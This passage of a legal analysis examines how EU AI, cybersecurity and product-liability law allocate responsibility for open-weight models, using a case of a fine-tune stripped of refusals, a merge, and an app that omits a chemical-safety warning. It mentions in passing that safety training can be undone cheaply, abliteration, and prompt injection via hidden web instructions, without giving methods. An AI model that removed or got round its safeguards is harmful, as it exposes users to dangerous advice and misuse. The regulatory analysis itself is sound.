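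The rule does much worse as a measure of danger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten adversarial examples, for less than 20 cents. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. Gomes concludes that the most dangerous modifications are the ones regulators cannot see. Abliteration shows the mismatch even more clearly because it edits the weights without any further training. By contrast, a company that trained a model on 6 trillion tokens of harmless Finnish text would become a provider.

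A lawyer could argue that uncensored models fall under the broader wording about "significant change". Removing refusals doesn't change a model's generality. Whether it changes the model's capabilities is debatable, because the original could already produce the forbidden text and had only been trained not to. The systemic-risk part of the test doesn't support the argument for an ordinary model. The argument is strongest for an uncensored version of a systemic-risk model, where the modifier would also have real safety duties.

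The Commission may still adjust its approach. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has published answers to common questions under which a modifier's obligations may depend on how much the model was modified and who has operational control of the resulting system. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for 2026. If the review raised the 10^25 threshold, the fallback threshold for systemic-risk models would also rise.

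Lowering the one-third threshold would not do much for safety by itself. Someone who uploads an uncensored version of an ordinary open model would then need a copyright policy and a summary of the fine-tuning data, but would not need to test the model for safety.

### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

In a response to the Commission's draft, Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, propose keeping the compute threshold and adding a check for new or increased risks, which they call consequence scanning. A modifier who exceeds the threshold, or whose scan reveals a major new risk, would become a provider unless extensive evidence indicates otherwise. They prefer this to a stricter rule that would treat every fine-tune as a substantial modification until tests showed that its risks had not materially changed. The stricter rule would catch small changes that are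 dangerous, but many of the people and companies that modify models could not carry out the testing.

The scan draws on failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product can fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. For the first user's model, one entry might be explaining, without a warning, how to combine household chemicals. That failure is severe and fairly likely, and a customer would not notice it in time. A change counts as substantial if it considerably increases at least one relevant risk, such as discrimination, harmful falsehoods or help with biological weapons. Hacker and Holweg make an exception for a change that increases one risk but reduces several others that matter more for the system's purpose.

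Under this test, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally not make anyone a provider, but fine-tuning on hate speech would. Disabling a model's refusals by altering its weights would usually count as a substantial modification however little compute it took, so the test covers both abliteration and the first user's fine-tune. The paper's classification of modifications does not include merging. Someone could scan a merge in the same way, but would need to know what had been done to both parent models.

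They do not want every serious danger to confer provider status. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated manual and a worker gets hurt. They would leave that case to ordinary negligence law, because the fault lies in the choice of documents and model tests would not reveal it.

An increase in ordinary risks would trigger the documentation and copyright duties, and only an increase in systemic risk would trigger the safety duties as well. Since this would still require little safety work on an ordinary model, they also propose changing the law so that anyone who makes a substantial modification must carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before release. For a minor modification, a written analysis of the consequences and some documentation would be enough, and small firms could use templates.

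Joint testing is the second part of the scheme. The original developer tests the base model on general benchmarks, and the modifier tests the new version in the setting where people will use it. Running the same tests on both versions then shows how they differ. Suppose testers put the drain question to each version 200 times. The lab's model omits the warning twice, the first user's version 130 times and the merge 170 times. Removing the safety training then caused most of the failures, and the merge made the problem somewhat worse. Hacker and Holweg want liability to be based on the same comparison, although product liability law has its own concept of substantial modification.

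To make such comparisons possible, they propose two voluntary public databases. Developers would deposit unmodified copies of their base models in one, and modifiers would record the main features of their changes in the other. If a developer had not deposited a copy, a new law could presume that the base model was at fault. The developer could rebut this presumption by providing documentation or by showing evidence to a neutral third party in confidence.

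### An uploader who will not cooperate

Hacker and Holweg's test classifies the first user's modification correctly, but it relies on that user to run the scan and act on the result. The user can also ignore both databases, since they are voluntary. A regulator could run the scan instead and conclude that the change was substantial. It would then have to find the user and show that the upload was a commercial activity, a condition the test leaves in place. The modified model would most likely have no provider, as under the one-third rule.

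Joint testing is more robust because, with open weights, it can be done without the uploader's help. The app company or the second user could have asked both the lab's model and the merge the drain question in an afternoon. The database of base models would add little, since the lab's weights are already public. A record of modifications would be more useful, given how many uploads on Hugging Face name no parent. The uploaders with the most to hide would not take part, but if most honest ones did, a missing entry would still give an integrator a reason to test more carefully.

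Honest uploaders would lose some of the certainty that the compute rule gives them. "Major risk" has no numerical threshold, and two careful people could disagree about whether a fine-tune for violent fiction creates such a risk. Some hobbyists might respond by publishing anonymously, which would make the problem worse. The test is therefore better suited to companies that modify models commercially, since a regulator can find them and ask to see the scan.

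### Article 25 and high-risk systems

Article 25 of the AI Act can also make a modifier or integrator a provider, and it has no compute threshold. It applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, not to models. A system is high-risk if it performs certain safety functions in regulated products, or if its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. Once the postponed rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system will have to manage risks, document the system, arrange human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements.

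A company can become the provider of a high-risk AI system without changing the model's weights. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a firm that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. Article 25(1)(c) makes the firm the provider because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

The boundary is less clear when employees use a general assistant for part of such a task. Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes a provider as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if staff check the results. Schnurr is less certain about staff who rank candidates themselves and use the assistant only to summarise CVs, and he warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. He also finds the rule poorly suited to AI agents that end up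 performing high-risk tasks nobody assigned them.

Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. The original conformity assessment must not have foreseen the modification, which must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or change the system's purpose. Schnurr lists fine-tuning on different data and replacing safety filters among the changes that may alter a system's risks. A company that replaced the model inside an approved recruiting tool with an uncensored merge would very likely become the tool's provider, regardless of how much compute the merge used. This test tracks danger more closely than the one-third rule, but it requires an earlier assessment for comparison, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have.

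Article 25(1)(a) covers a company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg would extend this to general-purpose models, so that a firm offering an unchanged open model as "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider. They accept that a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid the rule, so it would rarely apply to community uploaders.

None of these provisions applies to a bare upload, because a file of weights is not a system. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 also applies to systems. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a provider who presents a system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, would count as intending those uses. A model page that recommends a merge "for any task" makes a similarly broad claim, but the uploader has supplied only a component. Someone who packaged the same merge as a ready-to-run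 program for ranking CVs, and supplied it commercially, would be the provider of a high-risk system. The drain-cleaning company does supply a system, but advice on cleaning and home repair is not on the high-risk list.

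## The Cyber Resilience Act and the invention of the open-source steward

The two users who altered the lab's model have no obligations under the AI Act. In 2022, open-source programmers feared that they would be held responsible for software they gave away, because the European Commission had proposed cybersecurity rules that might treat them as its manufacturers. The dispute ended with a new legal role, the open-source steward, for organisations that support free software for commercial use without being its manufacturer. Stewards have only a few light duties.

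### The 2022 draft and its critics

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, such as smart fridges and phone apps. The 2022 draft required suppliers to certify that their own software met the law's requirements. One requirement, according to the Open Source Initiative's submission *What is the Cyber Resilience Act*, was that the software have no critical vulnerabilities.

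The draft exempted free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, critics found this too narrow because companies develop a lot of open-source software to support their own business. If a bank's engineers maintained a free database tool during working hours, it was unclear whether the tool was commercial.

The Python Software Foundation publishes the Python programming language and runs PyPI, a public repository of Python packages. In April 2023 its executive director, Deb Nicholson, objected to the draft Cyber Resilience Act and a companion proposal on product liability. FOSSlife's *Potential Impacts of Cyber Resilience Act on Open Source Projects* quotes her warning that the foundation could "potentially be financially liable for any product that includes Python code" without having earned anything from those products. The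 foundation asked lawmakers to exempt public repositories and the hobbyists who share packages on them.

Other groups objected to how lawmakers meant to identify commercial software. In an open letter of 17 April 2023, the Eclipse Foundation and other signatories urged lawmakers to take account of how open-source projects work. In July the Apache Software Foundation criticised a draft before the European Parliament that would generally have treated a project as commercial if company employees controlled what went into it. Debian, a volunteer operating system project, said in December that it could not apply such tests because it did not track who employed its contributors.

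By then negotiators had settled the text. In *EU's Cyber Resilience Act Passes with Wins for Open Source* (2024), the Python Software Foundation welcomed a clause under which supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if its maker does not monetise it. How people developed the software, or who paid for it, no longer matters. Contributors have no duties for projects they are not responsible for. Lawmakers created the steward for the organisations behind many projects, and the foundation called it "a brand new idea in European law". Eclipse's director, Mike Milinkovich, was also "pleased with the outcome", according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act*. The Python foundation kept watching the liability proposal, which has its own open-source exclusion.

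### What stewards and manufacturers owe

A steward must be a legal person whose purpose includes sustained, systematic support for particular free and open-source products meant for commercial use, and it must ensure that those products remain viable. GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024) notes that the category includes businesses that publish open-source software, as well as foundations.

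| Role | Duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor who does not control releases | None | None |
| Individual who publishes free software without monetising it | None | None |
| Steward | Security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reporting | None |
| Manufacturer | Secure design, risk assessment, documentation, vulnerability handling, reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

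The steward's security policy must encourage developers to build secure software, fix vulnerabilities and share what they learn about them. In practice it can be a short file in the project's repository with an address for reporting flaws, according to a guide for stewards by OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security. Authorities can ask to see the policy, but they cannot demand the risk assessment or list of software components that they can require from a manufacturer.

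A steward's reporting duties depend on what it does for the project. If its engineers help develop the software, it must report vulnerabilities that it knows attackers are exploiting. If it provides the servers on which others develop the software, it must report severe security incidents on those servers. An organisation that only handles branding, events or donations has neither duty.

A steward that breaks these rules can be ordered to correct the problem but not fined. Article 64(10) of the Act excludes fines for any infringement by a steward, and heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* also describes stewards as exempt. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Obligations* (2026) warns that a steward that fails to report faces the same fines as a manufacturer, but this appears to be a mistake.

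Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer that builds free code into its own product. It must exercise due diligence so that the component does not compromise the product's security, even if the component's author has no duties. When it finds a vulnerability in the component, it must report it "upstream", to whoever maintains the code, and share any fix it has made. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance says a manufacturer need not report upstream if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, or if the component no longer has a maintainer. It must still deal with the vulnerability in its own product.

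Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Almost all of the Act's other provisions, including the steward's reporting duties, apply from 11 December 2027, so stewards have no obligations under it yet.

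### Control and money in the July 2026 guidance

The Commission approved non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Formal adoption has to wait for the translations, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, whoever publishes free software and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution is responsible for it. The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), adds that technical permission to change the code is not enough. Control thus identifies the responsible person but doesn't make the software commercial. Apache had opposed using control to classify software as commercial.

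That person is a manufacturer if they charge for the software or use free software to sell something else, as with a free VPN app that offers paid servers. Requiring personal data also makes them a manufacturer, unless they use the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Selling optional support does not, provided that people can get the software without it. A donation link doesn't either, even if the donations exceed the costs, but a publisher who gives security updates only to donors is in effect charging a price.

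The draft is lenient towards non-profit organisations. In one of its examples, a non-profit publishes a free browser that earns money from search engines. The non-profit is not a manufacturer if it spends everything left after costs on non-profit goals, though it may be a steward.

The Cyber Resilience Act treats individuals and organisations differently. A programmer who offers paid and free versions of the same tool is the manufacturer of the paid version and has no obligations for the free one. If she offers them through a company instead, the company becomes the steward of the free version. The extra burden is small, but it depends on whether she has set up a company rather than on the tool's risks.

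The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, complains that the Commission did not exempt organisations that give a project only incidental support. The worry is understandable, because the Act's preamble lists hosting software among the forms of sustained support. But a company that lends a project a server is probably not a steward, since a steward must also aim to support the project systematically and ensure its viability. In one example in the draft guidance, a public package repository has no obligations for a library that an individual developer uploads and maintains. The Coalition still has a point, because one sentence in the guidance would have removed the doubt.

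Many projects may have no steward, and nothing in the Act requires an organisation to become one. CPANSec, the security group for the Perl language's package archive, told the Commission that individuals maintain and publish most open-source projects, and asked for guidance on how a steward could take on a hobby project.

### Whether model weights are software

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that the Act counts only computer code as software. According to the March draft, computer code can mean machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Weights are numbers that a program uses in calculations, much as a payroll program uses a table of tax rates, so they are neither kind of code. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) likewise distinguishes weights from source code. On a literal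 reading, a file containing only weights is outside the Act.

A court could take a broader view, because a language model's behavior depends far more on its weights than on the short program that runs them. Uploads to a hosting site also often include code for loading the model, and some older file formats can execute hidden instructions when opened. That code is software on any reading, even if the weights are not.

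If weights did count as software, an open-weight model still might not be *open-source* software, because the steward rules require publicly available source code and it is unclear what a model's source code is. Qwen models under an ordinary open licence could qualify if the weights themselves count as source code, but most open-weight models would not qualify if the term means the training code and data. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* finds no consensus on the question. A company whose model did not qualify could not be its steward, a role with very light duties. If the release was commercial, the company could instead be the model's manufacturer, with the full set of duties.

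The company that sells the drain-cleaning app has less room to dispute its responsibility. From December 2027, an app that customers install on their phones is a product under the Act, and the company must secure all of it, including the merged model. If the model runs on a server, the server software is usually part of the product too, provided the company is responsible for its design and the app needs it to perform one of its functions. An app that customers use only through a web browser is normally outside the Act.

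But the Act covers only cybersecurity. If a web page contained hidden instructions that made the app reveal customers' addresses, the app would have a vulnerability. The missing warning about chlorine gas is a safety defect that no attacker has exploited, so the Act would not have required anyone to fix it. The Commission has said it may address the overlap between this Act and the AI Act in later guidance. For now, the law probably doesn't provide for a steward of model weights, so the idea has to be defended on its merits.

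### Patches and advisories for a model

When someone reports a flaw in an open-source library, its maintainers can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and release a new version. The steward helps ensure that this happens and that users hear about it. An advisory lists the affected versions, manufacturers check it against their products' component lists, and many computers then install the update automatically.

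A model's publisher cannot correct a faulty line, because the behaviour is spread over billions of weights. It can train the model further, test the result and upload a new version, which anyone running the original can adopt. Fine-tunes and merges do not change when the base model does. In principle, a modifier can copy the correction across. If the publisher has changed the base weights from w_0 to w_0′, the correction is

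δ = w_0′ − w_0,

and the modifier can add δ to a fine-tune of the old base:

w_A′ = w_A + δ.

Only testing can show whether the correction works in its new setting. In a merge that averages two models, correcting only one parent dilutes the effect:

α·(w_A + δ) + (1 − α)·w_B = w_merge + α·δ.

If both parents have equal shares, the merge receives half of the correction δ. It receives all of δ only if both parents descend from the same base and somebody corrects both, or if somebody corrects the merge directly. The first user's fine-tune is even harder to correct, because that user removed the safety training on purpose and has no reason to restore it.

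Advisories carry over better. A lab can announce that a version leaks data when it reads certain documents, and identify the file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so an automatic check would find exact copies and miss every derivative. To trace derivatives, uploaders would have to declare the parent model, and many don't. The lab's advisory might never have reached the app company, which knew only about the merged model.

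A more basic difference is who the flaw harms. A vulnerability in ordinary software mainly endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the patch. The same is true of the app company and its customers. But when a model's flaw is that it will help with an attack, the person running it may want that help. In the variant with the wiped computer, the attacker would keep the old merge, and an advisory explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards might even help them. A steward can therefore help with flaws that users want fixed, but can do very little about deliberate misuse.

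For that variant, the Cyber Resilience Act is more useful for the ordinary duties it places on software manufacturers. If the attacker got in through a flaw in a program on the stranger's computer, the program's manufacturer must report the exploitation once it learns of it, and from December 2027 will also have to handle such flaws. These duties help whichever model the attacker uses.

### Who could be the steward of a model

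The natural candidate for steward of a widely used base model is the company that publishes it and controls its releases, such as Alibaba for Qwen or OpenAI for gpt-oss. Under the March draft, a company is the steward of a component if it publishes and maintains the component for its own products and doesn't monetise it separately. If the company also sells a premium version, it can be the manufacturer of that version and the steward of the free one. By analogy, Alibaba could be the steward of a free Qwen model even though the AI Act treats it as the model's provider.

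Companies that publish open weights have the training data, engineers and computing power to correct their models, but they tend to lose interest in old ones once a successor is out. OpenSSF says an organisation may no longer be a steward once it stops giving a project sustained support, and recommends that it announce the change clearly. Old weights can remain widely used for years after support ends, particularly inside derivative models.

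A foundation could take over at that point. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the Eclipse, Linux and Apache foundations to count as stewards for software. A similar body could keep a contact address for a model, publish advisories and maintain a register of known derivatives. It could also pay for a corrective fine-tune, but could not retrain the model from scratch without the lab's data and a large budget. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, makes such a handover easier than most labs do because it publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models along with the weights.

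The first user's fine-tune has no such candidate. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out that an individual cannot be a steward, and the lab does not control what the user releases. The hosting site stores the file but has not agreed to maintain it. A foundation could offer to adopt the model, but it would need the cooperation of an uploader who prefers to stay anonymous, and few foundations would want their name on a model fine-tuned to remove its safety training. Popular, harmless fine-tunes are the most likely to find a steward.

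The merge has the same problem, so the integrator's duty of care matters more here than the steward's duties. Before building the merge into an installed app, the company would have to check it as a component, for example by finding out which models went into it and testing whether hidden instructions could take control of it. If the second user has deleted their account by the time a flaw appears, the company has no maintainer to notify and must correct the model itself or replace it. It would normally have to handle such flaws for at least five years, unless it expects people to use the app for less time.

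## The EU Product Liability Directive and the missing manufacturer

The customer might have recovered the cost of the hospital bill under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, but not under any of the EU rules described so far. The directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Liability is strict, so the manufacturer of a defective product owes compensation even if it was careful.

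The new rules cover products placed on the market, or first used in a business, from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date from 10 December to 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. If a court dates an open-weight model from its first upload, gpt-oss and Qwen3.8-27B fall under the 1985 rules, but an app launched in 2027 that includes either model falls under the new ones.

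Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August 2026. It found drafts in twelve other states and no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December. Where a state is late, an injured person cannot invoke the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

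### What the injured person has to prove

Under Article 10, the claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive does not cover defamation, discrimination or purely financial losses. Article 15 stops manufacturers from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract, so the "as is" disclaimer in most open licences does not protect them from that person's claim.

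A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may legitimately expect or that the law requires. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), by a group of law professors, points out that a court can judge this from the software's behaviour without examining its code, and that harm alone does not prove a defect, because some errors in software are unavoidable. An app that sells cleaning advice but omits a warning about chlorine gas still looks defective. A general notice that answers may contain mistakes would not change that, because under Recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

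The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove liability. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under Recital 48, which gives machine learning as an example, claimants need not explain how an AI system works. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that Christiane Wendehorst, one of the professors in the group, called this provision a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national courts will use it.

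Open weights make some of this easier to prove. If a copy of the merged model is still online, the customer's expert can ask it the drain question hundreds of times without the company's cooperation. If the second user has deleted the merge, the court can order the company to produce its copy. Causation is harder to prove, because the app only gave advice and the customer mixed the chemicals. The company could argue that the customer was partly at fault, which can reduce the damages, but that argument is weak when the customer did what the app recommended.

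### Free software and the company that builds it in

Article 2(2) excludes open-source software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. Read literally, the "or" keeps a program that volunteers wrote excluded even when a company later sells it. Under Recital 14, however, the directive should apply when someone supplies the software for a price or, subject to the same exception as in the Cyber Resilience Act, for personal data. Recitals cannot override the articles, but they guide interpretation, and a court would probably follow this one.

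The same recital protects people who merely contribute to a project or upload it to an open repository, unless they do so commercially. In principle, it also treats non-profit organisations as acting outside business. A company that publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid services can still be acting commercially. Januschewsky, a software developer in Austria, tentatively reaches the same view about a free tool on a company's website. A lab can therefore qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption and still be liable for injuries under this directive.

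Article 2(2) also adds less protection than it seems to, because placing a product on the market already requires a commercial activity. Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it did not place the product on the market. A hobbyist whose licence is too restrictive to count as open source can still use that defence, but bears the burden of proof.

Under Recital 15, the manufacturer of a commercial product is liable for defects in free software that the product includes, and the software's author is not. For the drain-cleaning app, this makes the company liable for a fault that the first user introduced.

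### Whether weights are software or information

Under Recital 13, information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of media files and e-books or "the mere source code of software". The directive does not define software, which the European Law Institute describes as a conscious choice. Without a definition, a developer could argue that a model's answers or its weights are only information.

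The argument about answers relies on the *Krone* judgment of 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The European Law Institute argues that an AI system should enjoy the same protection if it merely displays a recipe for a similar remedy that somebody else posted with a typing error. If the system generates the recipe itself, the institute reasons, its own functioning has caused the injury and its manufacturer can be liable. The drain advice is comparable to the generated recipe. The institute's view is persuasive but tentative, since the Court has not yet ruled on AI output.

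The argument for treating the weights themselves as "information" is that a file of numbers does nothing until a program loads it, just as source code does nothing until a computer translates it. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of software as computer code supports this. According to slides by BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, the German government's bill follows the recital by listing AI systems as software and leaving out pure source code and the mere content of digital files.

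Two recitals can be read to support treating model weights as a product. Recital 13 explains that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a computer runs a model by carrying out calculations with its weights, whereas an e-book is meant for people to read. Recital 16 also treats data files that control machines such as 3D printers as products. This suggests that a file's function matters more than its format, though a developer could reply that lawmakers had to add those files expressly and did not add weights.

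A court should probably treat weights as software, because otherwise a lab could take its model outside the directive by publishing the loading program separately. The classification matters to the lab because the directive defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a *product*. It hardly matters to the app company, because the app is software either way and a component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible".

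### Substitutes for a manufacturer who is abroad or unknown

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8 gives the injured person other people to sue.

| Defendant | When liable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A European firm that brings an American company's app to the EU market |
| Authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has appointed one in writing | A Chinese lab's representative in Ireland |
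| Fulfilment service | The manufacturer is outside the EU, which also has no importer or representative | A warehouse that packs and ships a robot toy |
| Distributor | The claimant cannot identify any of the above, or a manufacturer, in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month | A shop that resells the app |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, if consumers can buy from traders there and the platform appears to be the supplier | A marketplace that presents the app as its own |

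The Directive's list of possible defendants suits physical goods better than downloads. A company counts as a fulfilment service provider only if it offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, which nobody does for a file of weights. An authorised representative is a more realistic defendant, but the AI Act does not require non-EU developers of exempt open-source models to appoint one. The exemption can therefore deprive an injured person of a defendant in the EU.

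These substitutes do not cover the first user's fine-tune or the second user's merge, because an importer or distributor is liable only for a product that is on the market, and neither user put one there. A site that only stores files for uploaders can also invoke the conditional protection for intermediaries in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Denmark's draft law is stricter on distributors, who would have to prove that they were not negligent and would also be liable for negligence further up the supply chain, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

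### The lab's defences and the open licence

An injured person can sue the manufacturer of a defective component as well as the manufacturer of the finished product, and each is liable for the full amount. If the company had built the lab's original model into its app and the model had omitted the warning, the customer could have sued both. Under Article 11(1)(f), the lab would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the app's design, for example because the company had limited every answer to thirty words. American law has a comparable rule for component suppliers.

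The lab has a simpler defence in the actual chain. Article 11(1)(c) exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. The lab can run its original weights in court to show that they produce the warning.

The lab loses this defence if the defect came from a later modification within its control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates or if it "authorises or consents to" someone else's modification. An ordinary open licence expressly allows everyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading the lab has consented to the removal of its own safety training and is liable for the result. The first user would then not become a manufacturer even after selling the fine-tune, because Article 8(2) covers only modifications outside the original manufacturer's control.

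If an open licence counted as consent to every later change, a lab would be liable for every uncensored copy of its model, and a court would probably reject that reading. Under Recital 18 of the Directive, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. A licence goes further by permitting changes, but it does not give the lab knowledge of any particular change or control over it. Consent would be easier to find if the lab had promoted a partner's fine-tune on its own page. A cautious lab could also refuse permission to remove the safety training, since the AI Act's exemption allows proportionate safety restrictions in a licence.

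Bertuzzi treats a model that still receives updates as under its developer's control. That fits a closed model, which the developer can replace for everyone at once, but an open-weight developer can only offer a corrected file, not install it for users. Recital 51 excuses a manufacturer from liability for missing security updates when supplying or installing them is beyond its control.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

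Under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. Article 4(18) takes the threshold for "substantial" from product safety law, if that law has one. If not, the modification must meet two conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
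- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the level of risk.

Removing a model's refusals increases the risk, but it is less clear whether the change also meets the condition that the original manufacturer did not foresee it. A lab that fine-tunes its own model to test how easily the safeguards can be removed has foreseen the change. A more thorough assessment by the lab therefore makes it easier for a modifier to deny being the new manufacturer, a result lawmakers cannot have intended.

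Hacker and Holweg avoid this problem by taking the threshold from the AI Act. In their view, the Act displaces the EU's general rules on consumer products because it is the more specific safety law for AI. Anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act would automatically become a new manufacturer under the directive, if the other conditions of the directive's Article 8(2) are met. A company that modifies a model would then need to assess only once whether it has crossed the threshold.

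The proposal works well with the paper's own test of substantial modification, which takes risk into account, but badly with the Commission's one-third compute rule. Under that rule, a commercial seller of uncensored fine-tunes would be neither a provider nor a manufacturer. The legal basis is also uncertain for models, because the AI Act's definition of substantial modification refers to AI systems, and the compute rule appears only in non-binding guidelines. A one-way link between provider and manufacturer status would be safer for injured people. Every new provider would be a manufacturer, but a modifier could be a manufacturer without being a provider.

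A modifier who becomes a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. Someone who replaces a phone's battery can show that a defect in the screen has nothing to do with the replacement. Fine-tuning may change every weight, and merging combines two full sets of weights, so a modified model has no comparable untouched part. Someone who merges models commercially could at most test both parent models and show that one of them already lacked the warning.

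### The two cases, and the people left without a defendant

The customer's claim against the app company is strong. The directive covers software but not services as such, and the European Law Institute suggests telling the two apart by asking who chooses the software, decides when to run it, enters the prompts and checks the output. Here the customer does all of this, so the app is a product. Under Article 13(1), the company cannot pay less on the ground that the first user contributed to the harm. After paying, the company can seek a contribution from others who are liable under the directive, but the two users are not liable and the lab has a good defence. The company could still sue the first user for negligence under national law, if it could find them.

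Contracts may leave integrators worse off. Article 12(2) lets a small software company and an integrator agree that the integrator will not recover the cost of a defect from the software company. Bertuzzi notes that large AI companies might ask for the same promise in their licences, leaving small businesses to pay for faults in a large company's model. Germany's draft omitted the Article 12(2) rule because, as Freeman and colleagues report, the government considered ordinary contract law sufficient.

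In the variant, the stranger whose files an attacker wiped has a claim against the attacker under ordinary national law. The directive adds little, because the attacker is not a business and nobody supplied the merge commercially. The lab can show that its model had safeguards when released, and could also argue that the public does not expect a model to be safe when used for a break-in.

The stranger has a more promising claim against the manufacturer of whatever program let the attacker in. A security flaw can be a defect, and the attacker's part in the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the attacker guessed a password, the stranger may have nobody to sue except the attacker. A claim under the directive would cover only files the stranger did not use for work, and would fail if a free backup existed.

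Article 8(5) addresses victims who go uncompensated because no one is liable under the directive, or because the liable parties are insolvent or have ceased to exist. Member states may, but need not, pay such victims through existing compensation schemes or create new ones, "preferably not funded by public revenue". The clause refers to damage caused by defective products, so a state that wanted to cover the stranger would need to word its scheme more broadly. Similarly, European guarantee funds financed by insurers already compensate people hit by unidentified or uninsured drivers. But every driver has to buy insurance, and no comparable group pays in for open models. A levy on companies that sell AI products would raise money from businesses that can pay, though it would not make an anonymous uploader more careful.

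The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have harmonised the rules on disclosure of evidence and burden of proof in fault-based claims, which matter most against people who are not manufacturers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Hacker and Holweg call the withdrawal potentially hasty and think it leaves a significant gap, especially in enforcement. National negligence law still applies, and in their view it can require a developer to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse of its model. A claimant could sue the lab, or even the first user, for negligence whether or not anyone supplied the model commercially. The withdrawn directive might have made such a claim easier to prove, but it would not have identified an anonymous uploader.

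### Making integrators pay for flaws they may not see

The company is liable for harm caused by the missing warning, even though somebody else removed it. This makes sense for safety because the company chose the merge and knew that people would ask the app about chemicals. If the merge omits the warning in most of its answers, a tester would notice within a few questions. The company can also check every answer for dangerous mixtures before showing it, without knowing anything about the weights.

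Rare flaws are different. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent tests is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

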